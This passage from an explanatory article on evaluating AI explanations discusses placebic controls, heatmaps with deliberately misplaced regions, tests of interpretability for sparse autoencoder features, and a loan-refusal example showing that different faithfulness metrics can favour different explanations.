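| Model's prediction | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and its own heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the other model's heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Without the controls, the real heatmaps would seem to have reduced the error by two years. Most of that reduction came from the prediction, and the differences between the last four rows were not statistically significant. People rated random heatmaps well above the middle of the scale, although some noticed that the highlighted areas made no sense. The participants were guessing real ages, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the heatmaps would have helped them predict the model's behaviour.

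*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* used a map of whatever naturally catches the eye in a picture, made without the classifier, as a substitute explanation. The map's utility was 0.95 in the husky experiment, so GradCAM's benefit there did not come simply from having a heatmap to look at.

A placebic control can also show why confidence rises. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included one in a study of written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as the judges. The explanations raised the judges' confidence but did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. The control indicated that the increase in confidence came from the presence of text, not its content. Someone would need to repeat the study with people to find out whether they respond the same way.

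### Separate preferences, new cases and new people

People who have just finished a prediction test may rate an explanation by how well they think they did. The simplest remedy is to randomly assign some volunteers to choose between explanations and the others to predict the model's behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues found that preferences changed with the task, so those who choose should know what the explanation is for. The researcher should also report the preference and prediction results separately, not in a single score like Virgolin and colleagues' first one, which combined accuracy and confidence.

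The test cases should not have been used to produce or select the explanations. They should also differ enough from the examples to expose a false pattern. In the university-town example, another 50 applications from the same branch would not expose the mistake about age.

Several answers from one person are not independent evidence, since that person may be unusually good at the task. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* trained a program to write helpful explanations, then tested it with 1,277 recruits on 678 texts set aside for the test. The analysis of their 14,789 answers allowed for differences between people and between texts, because treating all the answers as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

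*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state which people, tasks and settings their findings are meant to cover. Many studies of explanations provide no basis for such a statement. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reports that more than 88% of the quantitative studies it reviewed did not justify their sample sizes.

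### Explanations with a known amount of error

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate an explanation has to be before it helps anyone. Nobody has a perfect explanation of a real model to compare others with, so the researchers invented an AI that followed a rule they chose.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw jagged curves and predicted whether the AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. Each curve was a random line to which the researchers had added a peak or a valley covering 15% of its length. A peak meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. The random part had bumps of about the same size, so the added shape was hard to find without help. A heatmap showed where to look but not whether the shape was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to examine the curve and work out the rule.

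The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group's heatmaps covered exactly the right part of the curve. For the other groups, the researchers moved the highlighted area sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the right part. Everyone completed 20 training trials, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then 20 test trials without the answers. The heatmaps stayed on the screen during the test, but their position was unrelated to the class, so it couldn't give away the answer.

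| Overlap with the right part | Average accuracy in the test | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would have produced 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, as the data were compatible with no loss or with a loss of almost 15 percentage points. The researchers found no significant drop between 70% and 55%, and they could rule out one of 10 points or more. They suggest that there is a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make little difference.

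A threshold is plausible, but the similar results at 70% and 55% are weak evidence for one. At 70% overlap, people's accuracy was already within five percentage points of chance, so it could hardly fall further. On an easier task, accuracy might have declined steadily over the whole range.

The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the test right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Less accurate heatmaps reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, and at 70% and 55% overlap nobody scored above 75%. Some participants described only the highlighted areas when asked what the AI was looking for, so they may not have realised they had to look at the curve underneath.

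Some people predicted the model's answers well without being able to state its rule correctly. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right rule, nine described a wrong one and two gave none. The other 11 may have learned to connect certain shapes with certain answers without being able to say how, because abstract curves are hard to describe. This might not matter to a lender whose staff only need to anticipate the model, but it would if they had to explain the model to a regulator. A study for that purpose should therefore also ask people to state the rule.

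The participants also rated five statements about the explanations. Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, those who gave higher ratings tended to predict better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, the correlations were mostly close to zero. At 70% overlap, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those shown fully correct heatmaps.

At 70% and 55% overlap, the ratings were almost bound to be unrelated to accuracy, because people's scores differed mostly by luck. The scores had standard deviations of 13.1 and 12.5 percentage points, and guessing on 20 questions would give about 11. The group with 85% overlap provides better evidence. Its scores had a standard deviation of 17.9 points and some of its members predicted well, yet most of the ratings were still unrelated to accuracy. In practice a researcher seldom knows whether an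 explanation is fully correct, and so can't tell whether the ratings are related to accuracy.

Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their results don't show how much the correct heatmaps helped. They also don't show whether the inaccurate heatmaps drew people's attention away from the right place or were just useless.

### Predicting where a feature will be active

Researchers can also use prediction to compare models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) studied the features that sparse autoencoders find in image models. In earlier research, people saw some images that activated a feature strongly and some that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues repeated this test but replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it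 was 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. People could apparently rule out one of the new images without knowing what the feature was.

This reverses the earlier ranking, in which ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its control, while ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above its own.

The researchers therefore designed a task with nothing to rule out. Participants saw a computer-generated picture that activated the feature strongly, along with nine photographs and heatmaps of where in each one the feature was active. They then clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected it to be active. The score depends on the new photograph's own heatmap, which participants did not see. If p is the share of that heatmap with lower values than the clicked spot, and m is the share with values below the heatmap's average, then

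score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose 70% of the heatmap is below average. A click on a spot with a higher value than 94% of the heatmap scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.9. A click on a spot with a higher value than only 35% of it scores 0.25.

A score of 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance, is the score for a spot of average value. Random clicks on the heatmap in this example would average 0.40. The more concentrated a feature's activity is, the lower random clicks score, so the scale slightly penalises concentrated features. People still did best with the models whose features were most concentrated, which makes that finding more convincing.

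The researchers tested two supervised models, trained on images with category labels, and four foundation models, trained more broadly for use in many tasks. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. They made the heatmaps with RISE, but these might be wrong, so they also scored the same clicks using another heatmap method, HSIC. In a separate task, people described features in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

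| Model | Type | Click score with RISE | Click score with HSIC | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 0.860 | 0.738 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Supervised | 0.803 | 0.692 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 0.797 | 0.722 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 0.796 | 0.724 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 0.714 | 0.578 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 0.710 | 0.649 | 3.68 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, with either heatmap method. The size of the gap is less certain, because DINOv3 was 0.064 behind with RISE but only 0.014 behind with HSIC. With HSIC, the smaller supervised model also scored below DINOv3 and CLIP. The written descriptions, which were scored without either heatmap method, support the general finding, because people agreed with one another more about ViT-B's features than about those of any foundation model.

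People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score with RISE and the least agreement between descriptions. A study that asked only how confident people felt would have ranked it first. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's interpretability and its performance on other tasks, though with six models they could easily have missed one. Repeating their control with uninformative images on the click task would also be useful, since someone who always clicked on the main object in the photograph might do quite well.

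### Why a computed faithfulness score does not settle the matter

All this is a lot of work, and a computer can score an explanation's faithfulness in seconds. Computed tests are useful for ruling explanations out, as weight randomisation can do for heatmaps that ignore the model. But different measures of faithfulness can favour different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues demonstrated this with three common ones:

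- Infidelity treats the importance an explanation gives each feature as a prediction of how much the model's score will change when that feature changes. It is the average squared error of those predictions, so lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the features the explanation picks out remain. Lower is better, because a small drop means that those features nearly produce the score by themselves.
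- Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed and the others remain. Higher is better.

Their example has four unnamed features. Suppose these are facts that count against a loan applicant: high card use, a new account, a recent application elsewhere and a short time in her job. The model's score for refusal is 20. Removing one fact at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations rank the facts in that order of importance, and each selects its top two.

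| Explanation | Importance of the four facts | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| R | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

P predicts the four drops perfectly, so its infidelity is zero. Q is wrong by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity, the average of the squared errors, is 102/4 = 25.5. P picks out card use and the new account. With only those two facts, the model's score is 1, so P's sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. With only the other two, the score is 6, so P's comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. Card use makes a large difference when all the other facts are present, but little when the new account is the only other fact.

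P scores best on infidelity, Q on sufficiency and R on comprehensiveness, even though every calculation is correct. R also scores better than P on sufficiency.

Faithfulness measures also disagree outside constructed examples. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, found that two of its faithfulness measures did not correlate with any of the others.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test depends on what the explanation is meant to tell its reader. If the lender's letter says two facts were enough for a refusal, sufficiency is the natural test. If it says the applicant would have scored much better without them, comprehensiveness fits. If it gives a number for each fact so that she can work out the effect of changing one, the lender should check infidelity. The letter's purpose and the legal rules that apply to it can narrow the choice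 further.

They apply this to a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved customer. Suppose a short credit history and high card use add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points to each of the joint causes, so a letter with room for two reasons names missed payments and enquiries. But correcting the card-use figure alone would remove all 4 points. If that figure was a mistake in the applicant's file, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

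These letters are meant partly to help people find such errors, which counts against the method. But ranking facts by the effect of changing each one alone can miss facts that matter. If either of two facts is enough to trigger a penalty and an applicant has both, changing one makes no difference, so neither would appear in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues offer no formula that avoids both problems, but they want lenders to state which measure they chose and why, so that others can challenge the choice.

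Even a well-chosen measure doesn't capture whether an explanation helps the reader. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* found that none of the faithfulness measures it tested predicted which heatmaps would help people. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, many people learned nothing from the heatmaps with 100% overlap, which were perfect by design.

### Choosing between a popular explanation and an informative one

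Suppose a lender has two explanations of its model and has tested them on new applications and new people, with these results:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 75% | 25% |
| Accuracy without an explanation | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy with the explanation | 62% | 78% |
| Gain | 2 points | 18 points |
| Share of the possible gain | 5% | 45% |

The lender should use B to check the model. In every 100 cases, a typical reader of A will be wrong about the model 38 times and a typical reader of B 22 times. A is hardly better than no explanation, since a reader without one would be wrong 40 times.

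A fairly small study would detect the difference between A and B. When planning their experiment, Baer and colleagues assumed individual scores would have a standard deviation of 17.3 points. On that assumption, with 50 people in each group, the 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points. A's gain of 2 points could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain that small, the lender would need about 925 people in each group.

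People who prefer A must also predict more accurately with B, on average. If the 25% who prefer B started at 60% like everyone else and then predicted perfectly, they would add only 10 points to the overall average. To supply the other 8 points, the 75% who prefer A would have to improve by at least 10.7 points on average when they use B.

Before relying on B, the lender should look at the controls. If explanations from another lender's model raise accuracy to 75%, only 3 of B's 18 points reflect anything particular to this model. The lender should also look separately at the cases it is worried about. If it suspects the model treats older applicants unfairly, it needs to know how well readers of B predict decisions about them, because accuracy could be poor for that group even though the average is 78%.

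Preference still matters if people are free to ignore the explanation. Suppose only the people who prefer an explanation read it, and everyone else stays at 60% accuracy. A then raises average accuracy by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points, and B by 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 points. B still helps more, but it would help less than A if everyone read A and fewer than one person in nine read B.

The lender can also use people's preferences to choose between explanations that do equally well. If a third explanation were as faithful as B and raised accuracy to 77%, the lender could reasonably choose whichever one people liked more, since a one-point difference is well within the margin of error. It would also help to ask the 75% who preferred A why they did. If they liked its short sentences, the lender could rewrite B in the same style and run the prediction test again.
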